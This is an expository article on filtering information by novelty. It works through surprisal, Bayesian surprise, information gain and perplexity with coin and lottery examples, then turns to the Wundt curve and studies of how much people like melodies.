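# Novelty as a filter for learning: Bayesian surprise, information gain and the Wundt curve

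## What it means to filter information by novelty

Filtering information by novelty means choosing what to take in according to how new it is to the learner. Learners have to choose because they cannot absorb everything. A reader has limited time, a student forgets, and engineers training a language model have limited computing power. Selecting only for newness would exclude a second copy of a newspaper the reader has already read. But it would admit a page of random letters, which is new to every reader yet does not help them predict the next such page. Much of the theory in this field is an attempt to fix this problem.

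Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on the problem, and their terms overlap in confusing ways. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collected 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complained that many studies, perhaps most, use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably.

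### Beliefs and bits

Most of the measures represent a learner's beliefs as probabilities assigned to several hypotheses about some part of the world. The probabilities before an observation are the prior, and those after it are the posterior. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

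Modirshanechi and colleagues give the example of someone who opens the curtains on fresh snow after a forecast of warm sunshine. To apply Bayes' rule with invented numbers, suppose she thought it 90% likely that the forecaster was reliable and 10% likely that he was useless. Suppose also that snow follows a sunny forecast 1% of the time from a reliable forecaster and 20% of the time from a useless one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.009 and 0.020. After rescaling so that they sum to 100%, the probability that he is reliable falls from 90% to 31%, and the probability that he is useless rises from 10% to 69%.

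The unit for such changes is the bit, the amount a person learns from one toss of a fair coin. The surprisal of an event, also called Shannon surprise, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave it. An event with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits, and the snow, which had an overall probability of 0.029, has 5.1 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source's outcomes. If a bus is on time nine days in ten, an on-time day has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and a late day 3.3, so the entropy is 0.47 bits a day. KL divergence is the average extra surprisal from expecting the wrong probabilities. Someone who thinks the bus is equally likely to be late or on time averages 1 bit a day, 0.53 more than someone who knows the true odds. KL divergence is zero only when the expected and true distributions are the same, and swapping them changes its value,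 here to 0.74 bits.

KL divergence can also compare one person's beliefs at two moments. Researchers call the divergence from a person's prior to their posterior Bayesian surprise, and for the snow-watcher it is 1.1 bits. Many authors, including Modirshanechi and colleagues, use "information gain" as another name for Bayesian surprise, but the term can also mean the drop in the learner's uncertainty, measured as entropy. For the snow-watcher that drop is negative, because she ends the morning less sure what to think of the forecaster than she was the night before.

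### Loss and perplexity

The same calculation is used to train language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the surprisal of "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The average surprisal over all the tokens in a text is the loss, which training reduces.

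Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprisal per token, which undoes the logarithm in surprisal. A model that gave probability 0.25 to every correct token would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Raschka warns that this is only an intuition, because some positions in a text are much more predictable than others.

Loss depends on both the text and the predictor, and comparisons can hold either one fixed. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, held the predictor fixed. A text's surprisal in bits is the shortest length to which a predictor can losslessly compress it, so he used Alibaba's Qwen3 models as compressors. With the 14-billion-parameter version, English news articles from 2026 compressed to 0.60 bits per byte and *Finnegans Wake* to 1.87, compared with 8 for raw text.

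Perplexity can also rank models, if they are all measured on the same text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a shared measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's figures on a sample of its code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted lines to those figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

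Neither comparison measures what a text is worth. *Finnegans Wake* takes three times as many bits to encode as the news, but that does not make it three times as instructive. Low perplexity does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a compact model of the standard design predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, it must get some other sequence wrong at very low perplexity.

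### Rare, improbable, instructive

Novelty, in the plain sense, is how rarely the learner has met something before. According to Barto and colleagues, detecting novelty means checking memory, whereas surprise comes from a conflict between an expectation and what happens. Neither is the same as a change of belief, and a lottery illustrates the differences among all three.

A fair lottery draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 equally likely results, so each one carries 23.7 bits of surprisal. The combination drawn has probably never come up before, so it is almost certainly novel too. But a viewer who is already certain that the machine is fair learns nothing about it from the draw, and her forecast for next week doesn't change.

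Now suppose the result is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Barto and colleagues take this example from the neuroscientist Günther Palm, who points out that this draw would astonish people far more than 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, although the two are equally probable. Palm's explanation is that the first sequence has a very short description. There may also be a Bayesian explanation, which is compatible with his. Suppose the viewer had allowed one chance in a million that somebody had rigged the machine to produce exactly 1 to 6. The result was certain if the machine was rigged in this way, and had a probability of one in fourteen million if it was fair. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result raises her belief in the rigging from one in a million to about 93%. She had no such hypothesis about 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, so that draw barely changes her beliefs.

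Belief change therefore depends on which hypotheses the learner is tracking. If the viewer only wants to know which numbers came up, the draw answers her question, and the KL divergence from her new beliefs to her old ones equals the draw's full surprisal of 23.7 bits. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) reports the same identity for language, that the surprisal of a word equals the KL divergence between a listener's probabilities for whole utterances before and after hearing it. The lottery is uninformative only for a learner who wants to predict something else later.

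Novelty and surprisal can also differ. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, imagine a kitchen from which the fridge has been taken for repair. The empty corner is novel but unsurprising to anyone who knew about the repair. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* describes the reverse case, a game in which a player has come to expect a new card every time. When an old card turns up, novelty falls and surprise rises.

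Xu and colleagues define novelty and surprise with similar formulas. Their novelty score is minus the logarithm of how often a situation has occurred overall, and their surprise score depends on how probable it was given the situation and action just before. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) goes further and treats the two as points on one continuous spectrum, set by a single parameter. Even if that is right mathematically, the two ends of the spectrum can rank the same event differently, as the fridge example shows, and a filter depends on the ranking.

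### Noise that learning cannot remove

A commuter who knows that the bus is late one day in ten still receives 3.3 bits of surprisal every time it is late. Her surprisal averages 0.47 bits a day no matter how long she rides. This remainder is called irreducible noise, which is unpredictability that no amount of learning removes.

The standard illustration is the "snow" on an untuned television. Its pixels change at random, so every frame has very high surprisal. Zarcone and colleagues add that the first frame is informative, because it signals that the set has broken and sharply shifts the viewer's beliefs. Each later frame is just as improbable but leaves those beliefs unchanged.

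A learner seldom knows which kind of surprise it has just had. *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* describes a task with this difficulty built in. Subjects saw a shape and heard a tone, then won or lost a few pence. At any time only one of the two predicted the outcome, and it was right 90% of the time. The experimenters switched which one was predictive five or six times in a session of 60 trials. After a single unexpected loss, a subject could not tell whether it was the one-in-ten exception, which they should ignore, or the first sign of a switch, which should change how they read later trials.

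Greene's compression figures leave the same ambiguity. The largest Qwen3 model he tried reduced the compressed size of the news by 25% relative to the smallest, and that of *Finnegans Wake* by 11%. What remains of Joyce's text after compression may be noise, or it may be structure that these models are too weak to find.

Learning progress, the speed at which a learner's prediction errors shrink, is one way to measure the difference. Errors stay low for the repeated newspaper and high for television snow, and they fall only when material is both unknown and learnable. Barto and colleagues describe similar early work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and collaborators, whose artificial learners received a "curiosity reward" for belief change, so that both the mastered and the unlearnable parts of their environment became boring. The weakness of learning progress is that it needs a record of errors over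 time, so someone's first days with a difficult language can look much like television snow.

### Seeking and keeping

The word "filter" covers both a learner's decision about what to seek and the later decision about what to keep. In a library, for example, a reader chooses which book to open, then which of its pages to take notes on. The first decision requires a prediction, because an item's actual surprisal is unknown until the item arrives. The learner must instead use the average surprisal over what might turn up, or a proxy such as how rarely anyone has visited that shelf.

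*Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) describes a monkey looking for fruit in a dense tree. If the monkey picks branches at random, it keeps returning to barren ones. Algorithms for the same problem add a bonus to the estimated value of each situation, and the bonus is larger for situations the learner has visited less often. This pushes the learner toward untried branches before it has found any fruit.

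A learner can calculate an item's surprisal as soon as the item arrives. Barto and colleagues observe that Bayesian surprise, however, can be calculated only after the learner has updated its beliefs. Using Bayesian surprise to decide which items to keep can therefore save storage, but it doesn't reduce the effort of processing them.

A learner that misjudges an item when deciding what to keep loses that item or stores something useless. Misjudging a source when deciding what to look at can do more lasting harm, because the learner may never return to discover the mistake, or may keep watching television static indefinitely.

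People may use one signal to choose where to explore and another to set how fast they learn. Xu and colleagues had 12 participants click through a hidden maze of images to reach a goal. The first search took 118 clicks on average, against roughly 10,000 for random clicking. After participants had found the goal five times, the experimenters secretly swapped two images, and participants needed about 68 clicks to find it again. In the model that best fitted these choices, novelty guided where participants went and surprise set how fast they revised what they had learned. The sample is small, though, and the rarely seen images lay closest to the goal, so seeking novelty was a good strategy in this maze.

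### Five things called value

Claims that novel information is "valuable" may refer to attention, liking, memory, learning gain or usefulness, and information can easily have one of these kinds of value without the others. To show that a wildly improbable event can get no attention, Zarcone and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers who are busy counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume. *Cube Interestingness* (2022), a data analysis paper that reviews the psychology, reports that people mostly attach positive feelings to the familiar. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite studies predicting that the woman at the window will remember more vividly the face of a stranger who happened to be walking past in the snow, even though she has no use for it.

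Even learning gain can mislead, because beliefs can move a long way in the wrong direction. If the forecaster was reliable but unlucky, the 1.1-bit change in the snow-watcher's beliefs took her further from the truth. Usefulness also depends on what the learner is trying to do. Last night's lottery numbers are worth a great deal to somebody holding the winning ticket, but their surprisal is the same for everyone who thought the machine fair. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* makes the general point that Shannon surprise takes no account of an event's value.

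Different kinds of evidence measure different effects of novelty. Ratings measure liking, eye-tracking measures attention, and recall tests measure memory. Experiments with exploring agents and training runs on selected data measure learning gain, but they measure usefulness only when the final test is something the learner needed to be able to do. When ratings of melodies peak at moderate novelty, forming the inverted U that psychologists call the Wundt curve, they show which melodies listeners like. A separate experiment would be needed to show that listeners learn most from the melodies they rate highest.

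## Bayesian surprise and information gain in theory

Theorists have tried harder to put learning gain into a formula than any other kind of value, mostly using Bayesian surprise and information gain. The two measures are equal on average, but a single observation can have positive Bayesian surprise and negative information gain.

### The two definitions

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, write Bayesian surprise as a formula. If P(M) is the prior probability of a hypothesis M, and P(M | D) is its probability after the observer has seen data D, then

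Bayesian surprise = sum over all M of P(M | D) × log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of times that each hypothesis's probability has doubled, with halvings counted as negative. The average is weighted by posterior probability, so the hypotheses that the observer now finds most probable count most. Itti and Baldi named their unit the "wow", which is a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis and is the same size as a bit. They wanted a measure that could predict where people look in a video, and they tested it by tracking viewers' eyes.

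The older formula comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, was interested in experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge, with no decision waiting on the result. He borrowed Shannon's entropy, written H, as the measure of a scientist's uncertainty, and took the information in a result to be the fall in that uncertainty:

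information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

To compare experiments before running them, a scientist can average this quantity over every possible result, weighting each by the probability she gives it. The average is the expected information gain, which information theorists call mutual information. Gureckis, in *A Note About Negative Information*, attributes a common confusion to two uses of the term "information gain". Information theorists often use it for the average, which cannot be negative, while statisticians and cognitive scientists use it for the gain from a single result, which can be negative. Gureckis had confused the two himself when he told a colleague on Twitter that information gain is never negative, which contradicted his own published work.

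### One toss of a suspicious coin

Suppose a coin is one of two types. Type A lands heads 90% of the time and type B lands heads 10% of the time. A learner is 90% sure that her coin is type A, and she tosses it once.

A tail has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so its surprisal is 2.47 bits. The two products are equal, so after a tail the types are equally likely. Belief in B has risen fivefold, or 2.32 wows, and belief in A has fallen by 0.85 wows. Averaging these changes with weights of one half gives a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits. The entropy of her beliefs has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two hypotheses, so the information gain is −0.53 bits.

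| Outcome | Probability | Belief in A afterwards | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.18 | 50% | 2.47 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Head | 0.82 | 98.8% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last two columns have the same average because the expected entropy reduction always equals the expected KL divergence, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) explain in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. (The equality generally fails for less common versions of entropy and divergence.) A learner can therefore use either formula to decide whether to toss the coin. But the choice of formula matters when she decides which results to keep, because the two formulas rank the results in opposite orders. A filter that kept results with high information gain would keep the head, which confirmed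 what she thought, and discard the tail.

In a passage that Gureckis quotes, Lindley allowed that a single result could have negative information gain, as the snow did for the woman at the window. He also proved that the average gain is never negative. Gureckis's intuition for the proof is that results that upset a belief are improbable under that belief, so they count for little in the average. In the snow example, the loss of 0.53 bits has a weight of only 0.18.

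The averages also show how expected information gain deals with noise. The learner's average surprisal is 0.68 bits a toss. If she knew the coin's type for certain, each toss would still have 0.47 bits of entropy, and this is the irreducible noise. The difference is 0.21 bits, the expected information gain. In general,

expected information gain = H(outcome) − average H(outcome, once the right hypothesis is known)

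The two terms are equal for television static, at least if the viewer knows that it is static, so their difference is zero. This subtraction is the main theoretical advantage of belief-based measures over plain surprisal.

### Experience and outliers

Now suppose a learner thinks a coin could have any bias from 0 to 1, rather than one from a fixed list of coin types. Statisticians often describe beliefs about the bias with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). A novice who finds every bias equally likely starts with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). After seeing 49 heads and 49 tails, she reaches Beta(50, 50).

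Both the novice and the veteran give the next head a probability of one half, so its surprisal is 1 bit for each of them. The Bayesian surprise is 0.28 bits for the novice and 0.007 bits for the veteran. After the head, the novice's forecast of another head rises from 50% to 67%, and the veteran's rises to only 50.5%. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, give the general rule that Bayesian surprise shrinks as the inverse of the number of examples seen. At Beta(100, 100), a head carries 0.0036 bits, half the veteran's figure. A novelty filter needs this property because the coin never becomes easier to predict, and a filter based on surprisal alone would keep scoring each toss at 1 bit.

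Like the fair lottery draw, an outlier that has no bearing on the question carries no Bayesian surprise. Suppose a coin of either type lands on its edge once in 10,000 tosses, and this toss does. The surprisal is 13.3 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same 1/10,000 and rescaling brings them back to exactly 90% and 10%. Itti and Baldi used a case like this to argue against systems that detect outliers by how improbable the data are under the single best model. Such a system would direct attention to the coin on its edge, though the event doesn't help tell the two types apart.

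### Adding up a sequence

So far Bayesian surprise looks like the better guide to single observations, but its values for successive observations do not sum to its value for all of them together. Neuroscientists met this problem when they tried to measure how much an observer learns about what an animal saw from one response of a neuron. In *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, DeWeese and Meister (1999) showed that the usual measure, which has the same form as Bayesian surprise, is not additive, and proved that only entropy reduction is.

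If we value a source by summing its Bayesian surprise, the total depends on how the data are grouped and ordered, as the suspicious coin shows. Two tails in a row take the learner from 90% sure of A to 50%, then to 10%. These steps carry 0.74 and 0.53 bits of Bayesian surprise, or 1.27 in total, but seeing both tosses at once would carry 2.54 bits. A tail followed by a head also totals 1.27 bits, though it leaves her belief where it started. A head followed by a tail totals 0.28. A source that repeatedly misled the learner and then corrected the error would therefore score very high.

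The entropy reduction avoids these problems but has a worse one. For the two tails it totals zero even though the learner has reversed her opinion, because being 90% sure of B is as certain as being 90% sure of A. In *Information and Inaccuracy*, the philosophers Roche and Shogenji describe an experiment on five rival hypotheses, one starting at a probability of 60% and the others at 10% each. A finding that levels all five at 20% has a negative entropy reduction, so the measure ranks it below a finding that changes nothing, and they doubt that any sensible journal editor would agree.

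*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) reports a companion result from DeWeese and Meister's paper, that the KL formula is the only measure that averages to the expected information gain and is never negative. So no measure of a single observation can have that average, add up over a sequence and never be negative.

Bezzi's *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* compares four candidate measures and concludes that the right one depends on the question. In one example, a rat is on a track with six positions, and one of its brain cells fires at about 20 hertz in one position and stays silent in the rest. That position is by far the most informative by the KL formula, but it can be the least informative by entropy reduction, because the firing rate varies there and is reliably zero everywhere else.

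### Bayesian surprise as a score

In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) offered a reason, based on decisions, to care about logarithms of belief ratios. He observed that scientists can seldom say in advance how useful their results will be, which makes it hard to choose experiments by their expected usefulness. He proved that choosing experiments by expected information is a special case of choosing them by expected usefulness, in which the decision is which probabilities to report. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the utility in this case as logarithmic, so it depends on the logarithm of the probability that the scientist gave to whatever turns out to be true.

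In the coin example, a learner who doesn't toss reports 90% for A and 10% for B, and expects a payoff of −0.47. If she tosses first and reports her updated beliefs, she expects −0.10 after a head and −1 after a tail, for an average of −0.26 when weighted by the probability of each result. The toss raises her expected payoff by 0.21, which equals the expected information gain.

Roche and Shogenji report that the logarithmic score is the only smooth score that depends only on the probability given to the truth and makes an honest report do better in expectation than any other. They show how a different rule can reward dishonesty. If the penalty is 1 minus the probability given to the truth, someone who is 80% sure of one of two hypotheses expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80%, but only 0.20 for claiming to be certain.

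Their account also explains why the two formulas give different values for the tail. The entropy reduction compares the payoff she now expects, −1, with the −0.47 she expected beforehand. The −0.47 was too optimistic because it depended on her old beliefs being sound. Given her new beliefs, her old report would earn −1.74 on average. Switching to 50% each raises her expected payoff by 0.74, which is the Bayesian surprise.

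Bayesian surprise is therefore always an improvement by the learner's own new standards, which may be wrong. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, show this with a program that reads handwritten digits. It moved from 10% on every digit to 95% on zero, a shift that carries 3.02 bits whether or not the image was a zero. They propose averaging the logarithms using probabilities from the best current account of what is true. By this measure, the program's shift was −7.11 bits when the image was mislabelled as a 3, and 3.25 bits after the label was corrected to zero.

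This version is also additive. After a tail and then a head, the learner is back at 90% for A, and by that final belief the tail was worth −0.53 bits and the head 0.53, which sum to zero. But a learner has to rescore old observations whenever her beliefs change, so the measure is better suited to reviewing what is already in memory than to deciding on the spot what to store.

### Is KL divergence the only consistent choice?

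Itti and Baldi's argument does not fully support their claim that theirs is the only consistent definition of surprise. They reason that probability theory is the only consistent way to handle uncertainty and that Bayes' rule is how to update on new data, so surprise must depend on the prior and the posterior. This leaves open how to compare the two. They choose KL divergence for its "well-known theoretical advantages", but these do not prove that it is the only consistent choice.

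Roche and Shogenji test the point against other measures. The sum of the absolute changes in probability, or of their squares, is also zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, and both look more natural than KL divergence because they are symmetric. The choice matters because the measures rank evidence differently. Suppose one result raises a hypothesis from 10% to 50%, and another raises a different hypothesis from 0.1% to 20%, with a single competitor in each case. KL divergence is larger for the second result (1.27 bits against 0.74), but the sum of absolute changes is larger for the first (0.80 against 0.40).

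KL divergence becomes the only option if we require either the logarithmic score or, by the result above, a measure that is never negative and averages out to the expected information gain. Other properties favour KL divergence without ruling out alternatives. Processing data cannot add information about where they came from, a principle that holds for expected KL divergence but not for the version built on squares. Ebrahimi and colleagues add that KL divergence is unchanged by any one-to-one re-expression of the unknown quantity, such as describing a coin by its odds instead of its probability of heads. *Contrast Information Dynamics* proves that surprisal lacks this property for continuous measurements, so the surprisal of a temperature reading depends on whether the thermometer is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

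Itti and Baldi's divergence averages over the new beliefs, while Modirshanechi and colleagues reverse it and average over the old ones. The woman who woke to snow after a sunny forecast changed her mind by 1.4 bits on Itti and Baldi's version and by 1.1 on the reversed one. For the tail, the figures are 0.74 and 0.53 bits. The reversed version averages 0.25 bits over the two outcomes of the toss, so it doesn't match the expected information gain of 0.21 bits.

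### Eighteen definitions in four families

People also use "surprise" to mean things other than belief change. Modirshanechi and colleagues collected 18 definitions, which are variants of ten measures, several of which take two forms when the world can change without warning. They sort the definitions into four families by what each one quantifies.

*Prediction surprise* is the mismatch between a forecast and an outcome. Its measures include surprisal, simple prediction errors and the "state prediction error", which is 1 minus the probability of what happened (0.82 for the tail). The state prediction error always rises when surprisal does, so the two rank all events identically, and data that fit one will fit the other equally well.

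*Change-point surprise* reflects how strongly an event suggests that the world has just changed. One measure, the Bayes factor surprise, divides the probability of the event under the learner's original beliefs by its probability under her present ones. Suppose she began with no idea about a coin and now expects heads 90% of the time. The probability of a tail was 0.5 under her original beliefs and is now 0.1, so the ratio is 5. If she also thinks that somebody swaps the coin before one toss in twenty, then by Bayes' rule she should put 21% of the weight on starting afresh after seeing a tail. If the coin lands on its edge, which is equally improbable under both sets of beliefs, the ratio is 1 and the weight stays at 5%.

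*Confidence-corrected surprise* is based on the idea that a violated expectation is more surprising to someone who was sure of it. It compares the learner's beliefs with what a complete novice would believe after this one observation. The head that carried 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise for the novice and 0.007 for the veteran has a corrected surprise of 0.44 bits for the novice and 2.3 for the veteran. A tail would also give the veteran 2.3 bits, so the figure mostly reflects how confident she is. A filter based on this measure would admit more observations as the learner became more expert.

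*Information gain surprise* includes Bayesian surprise and the related postdictive surprise, which measures the change in the learner's forecasts instead of her hypotheses. After the tail, her forecast of heads on the next toss drops from 82% to 50%.

The families of surprise measures are harder to separate in experiments than in theory. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that surprisal and the Bayes factor surprise rank events identically whenever the learner's original forecast treats all outcomes as equally likely, as it does in most of the experimental designs they list. A brain signal that tracks "surprise" in such an experiment could therefore reflect either measure.

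### Wrong hypotheses and wrong priors

As with the rigged lottery, whether the coin landing on its edge carries any Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses the learner holds. If she had allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the coin was unusually thick and landed on its edge one time in ten, the same event would have carried 4.0 bits. The formula does not specify which hypotheses a learner should include.

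Research on artificial agents has eased this limit but not removed it. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) describe agents that choose actions partly by expected information gain about their present situation and about how the world works. The researchers add a term for information about which rule governs a puzzle, so the agent makes the observations that best distinguish the candidate rules. But the agent must start with those candidates. They state that it has already learned a model of the game and lacks only the knowledge of what counts as a correct answer.

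A list of hypotheses that omits the truth can also create endless surprise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only A and B and is undecided between them. A head makes her 90% sure of A and carries 0.53 bits. If a tail follows, it brings her back to even odds and carries another 0.74 bits. Her beliefs will wander like this forever, returning to even odds at longer and longer intervals, and she will never settle on the correct forecast of 50%. Subtracting noise worked for the novice and the veteran, but it works only if the learner's hypotheses include one that describes the noise correctly.

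The learner computes expected information gain from her own prior, and Gureckis stresses that the real average can differ. His colleague Fred Callaway simulated a prior so wrong that almost every data point was very surprising, and information gain was negative on average. The same happens with the suspicious coin if it is really type B. The learner expects to gain 0.21 bits from a toss but loses 0.44 on average, while her Bayesian surprise averages 0.67 bits, about three times what she expected.

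Here her loss of certainty is an improvement, because she is moving toward the truth. But a filter based on expected information gain could have kept her from tossing the coin at all. If she were 99.9% sure of type A, she would expect only 0.0025 bits from a toss, so the filter would direct her to other sources. Someone who is confidently wrong therefore expects to learn little from the sources that could correct the mistake.

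### Information that changes nothing

Even with a correct prior and a complete list of hypotheses, information gain does not measure how useful an observation is. Suppose the learner sees one coin toss and must then bet on the next. She initially gives heads a probability of 82%, which rises to 89% after a head and falls to 50% after a tail. The toss's expected information gain is 0.21 bits, but it does not help her bet, because betting on heads is never worse than betting on tails. Seeing two tosses could help, because two tails would lower the probability of heads to 18% and change her bet.

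*Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024) addresses this gap with a measure of pragmatic information, which it defines as the information someone uses in making a decision. It compares this to free energy in physics, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Friston and colleagues address the same gap by adding a second term, so that their agents weigh expected information against how much they prefer the likely outcomes.

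Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a subtler mismatch between knowing how something works and knowing what it will do next. If each observation depends only on the underlying hypothesis, data can never provide more information about the next observation than about the hypothesis, and they often provide much less. A coin toss that gives 0.21 bits about the coin's type gives only 0.09 bits about the next toss. In the standard statistical models they studied, data provided only a small fraction as much information for prediction as about the underlying quantities, and the gap grew rapidly with more data. The best experiment for learning about the hypothesis may therefore not be the best for prediction, but they found that designing for the hypothesis and then needing predictions is a smaller mistake than the reverse.

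### The cost of a posterior

The coin examples took only a few lines of arithmetic because they used either two hypotheses or a beta distribution, which needs only two running counts. Baldi and Itti note that exact answers exist for the exponential family, a class of standard distributions such as those for coin tosses and bell curves. Elsewhere the learner must approximate. If a hypothesis consists of 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion hypotheses to update after every observation. Expected information gain takes even more computation because it needs a posterior for each possible outcome. Friston and colleagues avoid some of this work by scoring many simpler models from the posterior of one full model, without fitting each one separately.

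A common way to approximate the exact posterior is to replace it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, found by minimising a quantity called free energy. Some neuroscientists have used the minimised free energy as a measure of surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that it equals the surprisal of the data plus the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the exact one. A high value can therefore mean that the observation was improbable or that the learner's approximation was poor.

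## Ratings of art and music: the Wundt curve

Unlike Bayesian surprise and information gain, which concern a learner's beliefs, the Wundt curve is a claim about pleasure. It holds that people most like things of moderate novelty or complexity. Most of the evidence comes from people rating pictures or tunes on a numerical scale.

### From strong sensations to strange ones

The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt described the curve in 1874 to show how the pleasantness of a sensation depends on its strength. On his account, a barely noticeable sensation is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. As it grows stronger, it becomes more pleasant up to a peak, then less pleasant, and eventually unpleasant. The saltiness of soup and the heat of a bath both work this way.

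In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne replaced strength on the curve's horizontal axis with "arousal potential", the power of a stimulus to excite whoever perceives it. According to the summary of his theory in *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016), arousal potential depends partly on a stimulus's strength and on what it means for the person's survival, but most on what Berlyne called "collative" features, such as novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict. A person can detect these only by comparing the stimulus with something else, such as a memory or an expectation. A very quiet piece of music could therefore be too arousing for a listener if it was strange enough.

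Berlyne also broadened the vertical axis to include preference and the reward value that people reveal by their behaviour, as well as pleasantness. He accepted that these might not have the same basis in the brain.

The new horizontal axis, arousal potential, has no unit comparable to the decibel for loudness, so a researcher cannot say beforehand where on the axis a particular painting belongs. Much of the later argument about the curve comes from this problem.

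### How two rising curves make a hump

Berlyne attributed the shape to two systems in the brain. One produces pleasure and starts working at low levels of arousal. The other produces aversion and has a higher threshold, but can grow stronger than the pleasure. Neither response falls as arousal potential rises, so the hump appears only when we subtract aversion from pleasure, as in these invented numbers.

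| Arousal potential | Pleasure | Aversion | Liking (pleasure − aversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 13 | −3 |

Liking peaks at 3 because the step from 2 to 3 adds three points of pleasure and one of aversion, while the step from 3 to 4 adds one of pleasure and three of aversion. Aversion must have the higher threshold, because if it began first, liking would initially fall.

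The table can also be used to predict the effect of repetition. A piece becomes less novel each time someone hears it, so its arousal potential drops and it moves up the table. A complex piece that starts at an arousal potential of 5 should improve with repetition, from 1 to 6 to 8. A simple one that starts at 3 should decline, from 8 to 6 to 2.

Berlyne reported experiments on this in *Novelty, Complexity, and Hedonic Value* (1970). Ratings mostly rose with novelty, which fits a straight line as well as a hump-shaped curve. More tellingly, simple stimuli lost appeal when people encountered them again, while complex ones lost less or gained some, roughly as the two-system model predicts.

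### Melodies measured in bits

Early experimenters each chose their own measure of complexity. Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, used surprisal instead. A program called IDyOM, trained on 903 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies, estimated the probability, and hence the surprisal, of each note from the notes before it. For each melody they averaged the surprisal of the notes, giving longer notes more weight. They also averaged the entropy, which measures how uncertain the program's prediction was before each note.

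In their first study, 43 listeners heard 55 excerpts of real music, each about 30 seconds long and played on a synthesised flute, and rated how much they liked each from 1 to 7. The researchers discarded ratings where the listener recognised the tune, which left 1,906 ratings. A hump-shaped curve fitted these significantly better than a straight line did, whether liking was plotted against surprisal or entropy.

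The hump is lopsided and shallow, however. The fitted coefficients (−0.21 for the slope and −0.09 for the bend) put the peak for surprisal about 1.2 standard deviations below the average melody. If surprisal were normally distributed, only about one melody in eight would be on the rising side, and listeners would like the rest less the harder they were to predict. Adding the bend to a straight line raised the share of variance explained from 25.3% to 26.3%. For entropy, the straight line and the curve both explained 19.1%.

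Individuals also varied a great deal. When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each person's ratings, it bent downward for 31 of the 43 people, and on average it explained 12% of the variation. IDyOM only roughly predicts listeners' surprise. When another 24 people rated how unexpected the melodies sounded, the program's surprisal scores explained 13% of the variance in their ratings.

The second study gives better evidence for the curve. The researchers chose 12 of the melodies to span the full range of surprisal and played each one seven times to 27 new listeners. This time liking peaked at average surprisal and fell on both sides, and 23 of the 27 listeners' individual curves bent downward.

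### Surprise in an uncertain melody

Surprisal and entropy may also interact. In the first study, listeners seemed to prefer more predictable notes when the melody as a whole was uncertain, but this interaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019) found a clearer interaction with chords in *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* describes their result, which drew on about 80,000 chords from pop songs. Listeners enjoyed a chord most when they were unsure what was coming and it turned out to be unsurprising, or when they felt sure and it surprised them. Plotted against surprisal and entropy, pleasure forms a saddle, with the inverted U along one diagonal.

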